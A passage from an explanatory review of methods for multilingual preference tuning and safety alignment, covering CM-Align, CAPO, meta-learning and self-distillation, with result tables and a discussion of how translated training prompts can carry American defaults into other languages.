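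GPT-4o also judged the final models by the same values it had used to choose the training answers. The experiment therefore shows that varied answers let a model learn a preference, but it does not show that people in Brazil or India liked the resulting assistant better. *PLURAL* trained a model on the Community Alignment comparisons as a baseline for its own dataset, not to compare native prompts with translated ones.

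### Using English answers as a guide

The case that preference tuning transfers across languages is strongest where people in different countries want much the same thing. *Pak3H* (2026), which presents an Urdu benchmark, cites an experiment on toxic text, such as insults and threats, in 17 languages. Preference tuning on English alone lowered the toxicity rate of one small multilingual model from 46.8 to 3.9 percent.

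Newer methods use a model's stronger English answers to choose training examples in other languages. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 30 answers to each prompt in every training language. They used the English answer most similar to the other English answers as a reference. In each other language, they labeled the answer most similar to the reference as preferred and the least similar as rejected. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, using no human judgments.

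The training prompts were machine translations from English into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. One of the tests was OMGEval, whose requests have been adapted to each language's setting and checked by people. The table shows the models' win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged over seven languages, in percent:

| Model | Original | DPO on randomly chosen pairs | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
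| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 32.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.2 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 46.9 | 55.3 |

Training on randomly chosen pairs helped little, so most of the gain came from how the pairs were chosen. The models also improved in Bengali and German, although the training data included neither language. Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-3.5 in Bengali rose from 59.5 to 81.5 percent. These high rates partly reflect GPT-3.5's weakness in Bengali, since the original Llama won only 38.5 percent of comparisons in French.

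Transfer raised accuracy by fewer points when the model barely knew the language. On MGSM, CM-Align raised Llama 3.2's accuracy in Swahili from 51.2 to 61.2 percent, but Qwen2.5's only from 3.2 to 8.0 percent.

The method could also strengthen American defaults. Suppose a model's English answer gives 911 as the emergency number, while its Spanish answers are split between 911 and 112. The Spanish answers that agree with the English one would tend to be preferred, even for users in Madrid. Agreement with English is a good sign that an answer is correct in mathematics, but a poor one when the correct answer depends on the country. OMGEval's localized requests might include a few such cases, but an overall win rate would not show how the model handled them.

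*CROCO* used an English-trained reward model to rank a model's own answers, a method that doesn't require the answers to match English content. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on translated examples. This lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores on a set of European language and knowledge tests by an average of about 6 points across seven languages, whereas DPO on the model's own answers raised them by about 0.4 points. The largest drop from fine-tuning was 11.3 points, for the smaller Aya model in Italian. Translation can't be the only reason for the drops, since scores also fell in English, where the examples weren't translated.

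A small amount of human correction can replace ranking by a model. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) treated a machine translation as the rejected answer and a person's corrected version as the preferred one. It used only 800 such pairs, in eight languages, and changed the DPO loss to give clear preferences more influence. The resulting model favored the corrected version about 16 percent more often than one trained with ordinary DPO, though it did worse in English. The model learns better wording from the corrections, but every source sentence came from English. The corrections also vary in value. In one of the paper's examples, the German translation and its "correction" are identical, so that pair contains no preference.

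### Learning from 100 comparisons

Meta-learning prepares a model to learn a new language's preferences quickly. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treat each language *τ* as a separate task with its own preference loss *L<sub>τ</sub>*. Before the model sees the target language, they train its parameters *ω* to minimize

$$L_{\text{meta}}(\omega)=E_\tau\Big[L_\tau\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla L_\tau(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

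The expression inside the parentheses is the model after one training step of size α in language *τ*, and *E<sub>τ</sub>* averages over languages. The formula therefore favors a starting point that performs well after a small adjustment, even if it isn't the best model before that adjustment. With α = 0, it reduces to ordinary training on all the languages together.

With 100 comparisons in the target language, meta-learning improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The advantage shrank with more data in the larger of the two models, BLOOM 7.1B. After 40,000 French comparisons, the meta-learned version won 71.4% of the time against the original model, compared with 73.7% for ordinary joint training and 67.4% for plain DPO. In the smaller model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, meta-learning stayed well ahead.

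The method doesn't seem to need closely related languages. When French was the target, training first on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada worked about as well as training on four Romance languages.

However, much of the data behind the 100 comparisons came from Okapi, where ChatGPT rather than native speakers had ranked the answers. The judge was a reward model trained on the full set of comparisons, so it probably shared their biases. Lin and colleagues show that a model can adapt to this kind of data with very few examples. The method would be most valuable if it also worked with 100 comparisons from Yoruba speakers about their own questions, but this has not been tested.

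### Safety training without new answers

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one copy of a model to train another. The first copy saw a harmful request in both English and a second language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the second language. The second copy saw only the request in the second language. Training moved the second copy's word probabilities toward the first copy's, so refusals the model had already learned in English could carry over to the second language. The method needs translated requests but no example answers.

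The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail, a set of translated harmful requests, in percent. Neither Javanese nor Swahili was in the training data:

| Model and language | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Javanese | 19.7 | 35.9 | 23.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 63.8 |
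| Qwen3 8B, ten languages | 21.7 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Javanese | 39.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Swahili | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten languages | 21.2 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 2.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's average failure rate but nearly doubled it in Javanese. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this. The result did not repeat with Llama 3 or on the study's second safety test, where the Javanese rate fell slightly. The increase in Swahili was only about one point, too small to mean much.

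The Swahili figures for Qwen3 mostly reflect invalid answers rather than unsafe ones. Qin and colleagues count both as failures, and after self-distillation, invalid answers accounted for 57.1 of the 63.8 points and unsafe answers for only 6.7. The model could reason safely in English but usually could not write a usable answer in Swahili. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible in the other languages, so Qwen3's increase in Javanese probably reflects more harmful answers.

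Fine-tuning left Llama 3 with low failure rates but cut its score on a multilingual knowledge exam from 48.2 to 17.7 percent and its math score from 56.0 to 20.8 percent. Self-distillation left both scores almost unchanged, though neither test would detect over-refusal.

Training a model on another model's refusals can make it more vulnerable to attacks. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Without filtering, attacks on the student model succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often because some of the teacher's refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals made the increase smaller.

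Training in English does not always transfer best to other languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models on reasoning tasks in one of 11 languages at a time and tested them in the others. Much of the improvement carried over. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from training in their own. These tasks have checkable answers, so they are a favorable case for transfer.

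### Translated prompts against native ones

None of these experiments compares a model trained on translated prompts with the same model trained on an equal number of prompts written by native speakers. Aakanksha and colleagues come close, but native speakers wrote both their global and their local prompts. The Finnish project compared English preference pairs with Finnish ones, but it did not compare translated questions with questions Finns would ask. Wu and colleagues varied the language of the reward model instead of the prompts.

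The tests also have little to say about American assumptions:

| Experiment | What the tests contain | Could they reveal American defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Translated requests without cultural references, and news summaries | No |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Native and translated harmful prompts, and translated general requests | No, though they reveal local harms |
| CM-Align | Localized requests, and translated math and programming problems | Possibly, but the scores don't separate them |
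| CROCO | Translated open-ended requests, and language and knowledge tests | Not separately |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts from the preference data, scored by a reward model | No |
| Qin and colleagues | Translated harmful requests, exams and math problems | No |

The cultural tests of the Arabic comparisons and of Sahu and colleagues' model are more relevant because they measure knowledge of customs outside the United States. But a model may have that knowledge without using it by default.

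Comparing translated and native prompts directly would not be very expensive. A developer could train one copy of a model on each, using the same number of prompts and having speakers of the language judge both sets of answers. It could then test both copies on general requests and on questions whose correct answers depend on the country, like those of Mor-Lan and colleagues. If native prompts mattered mainly for local knowledge and defaults, the two copies would do about equally well on the general requests and differ on the country-dependent questions.
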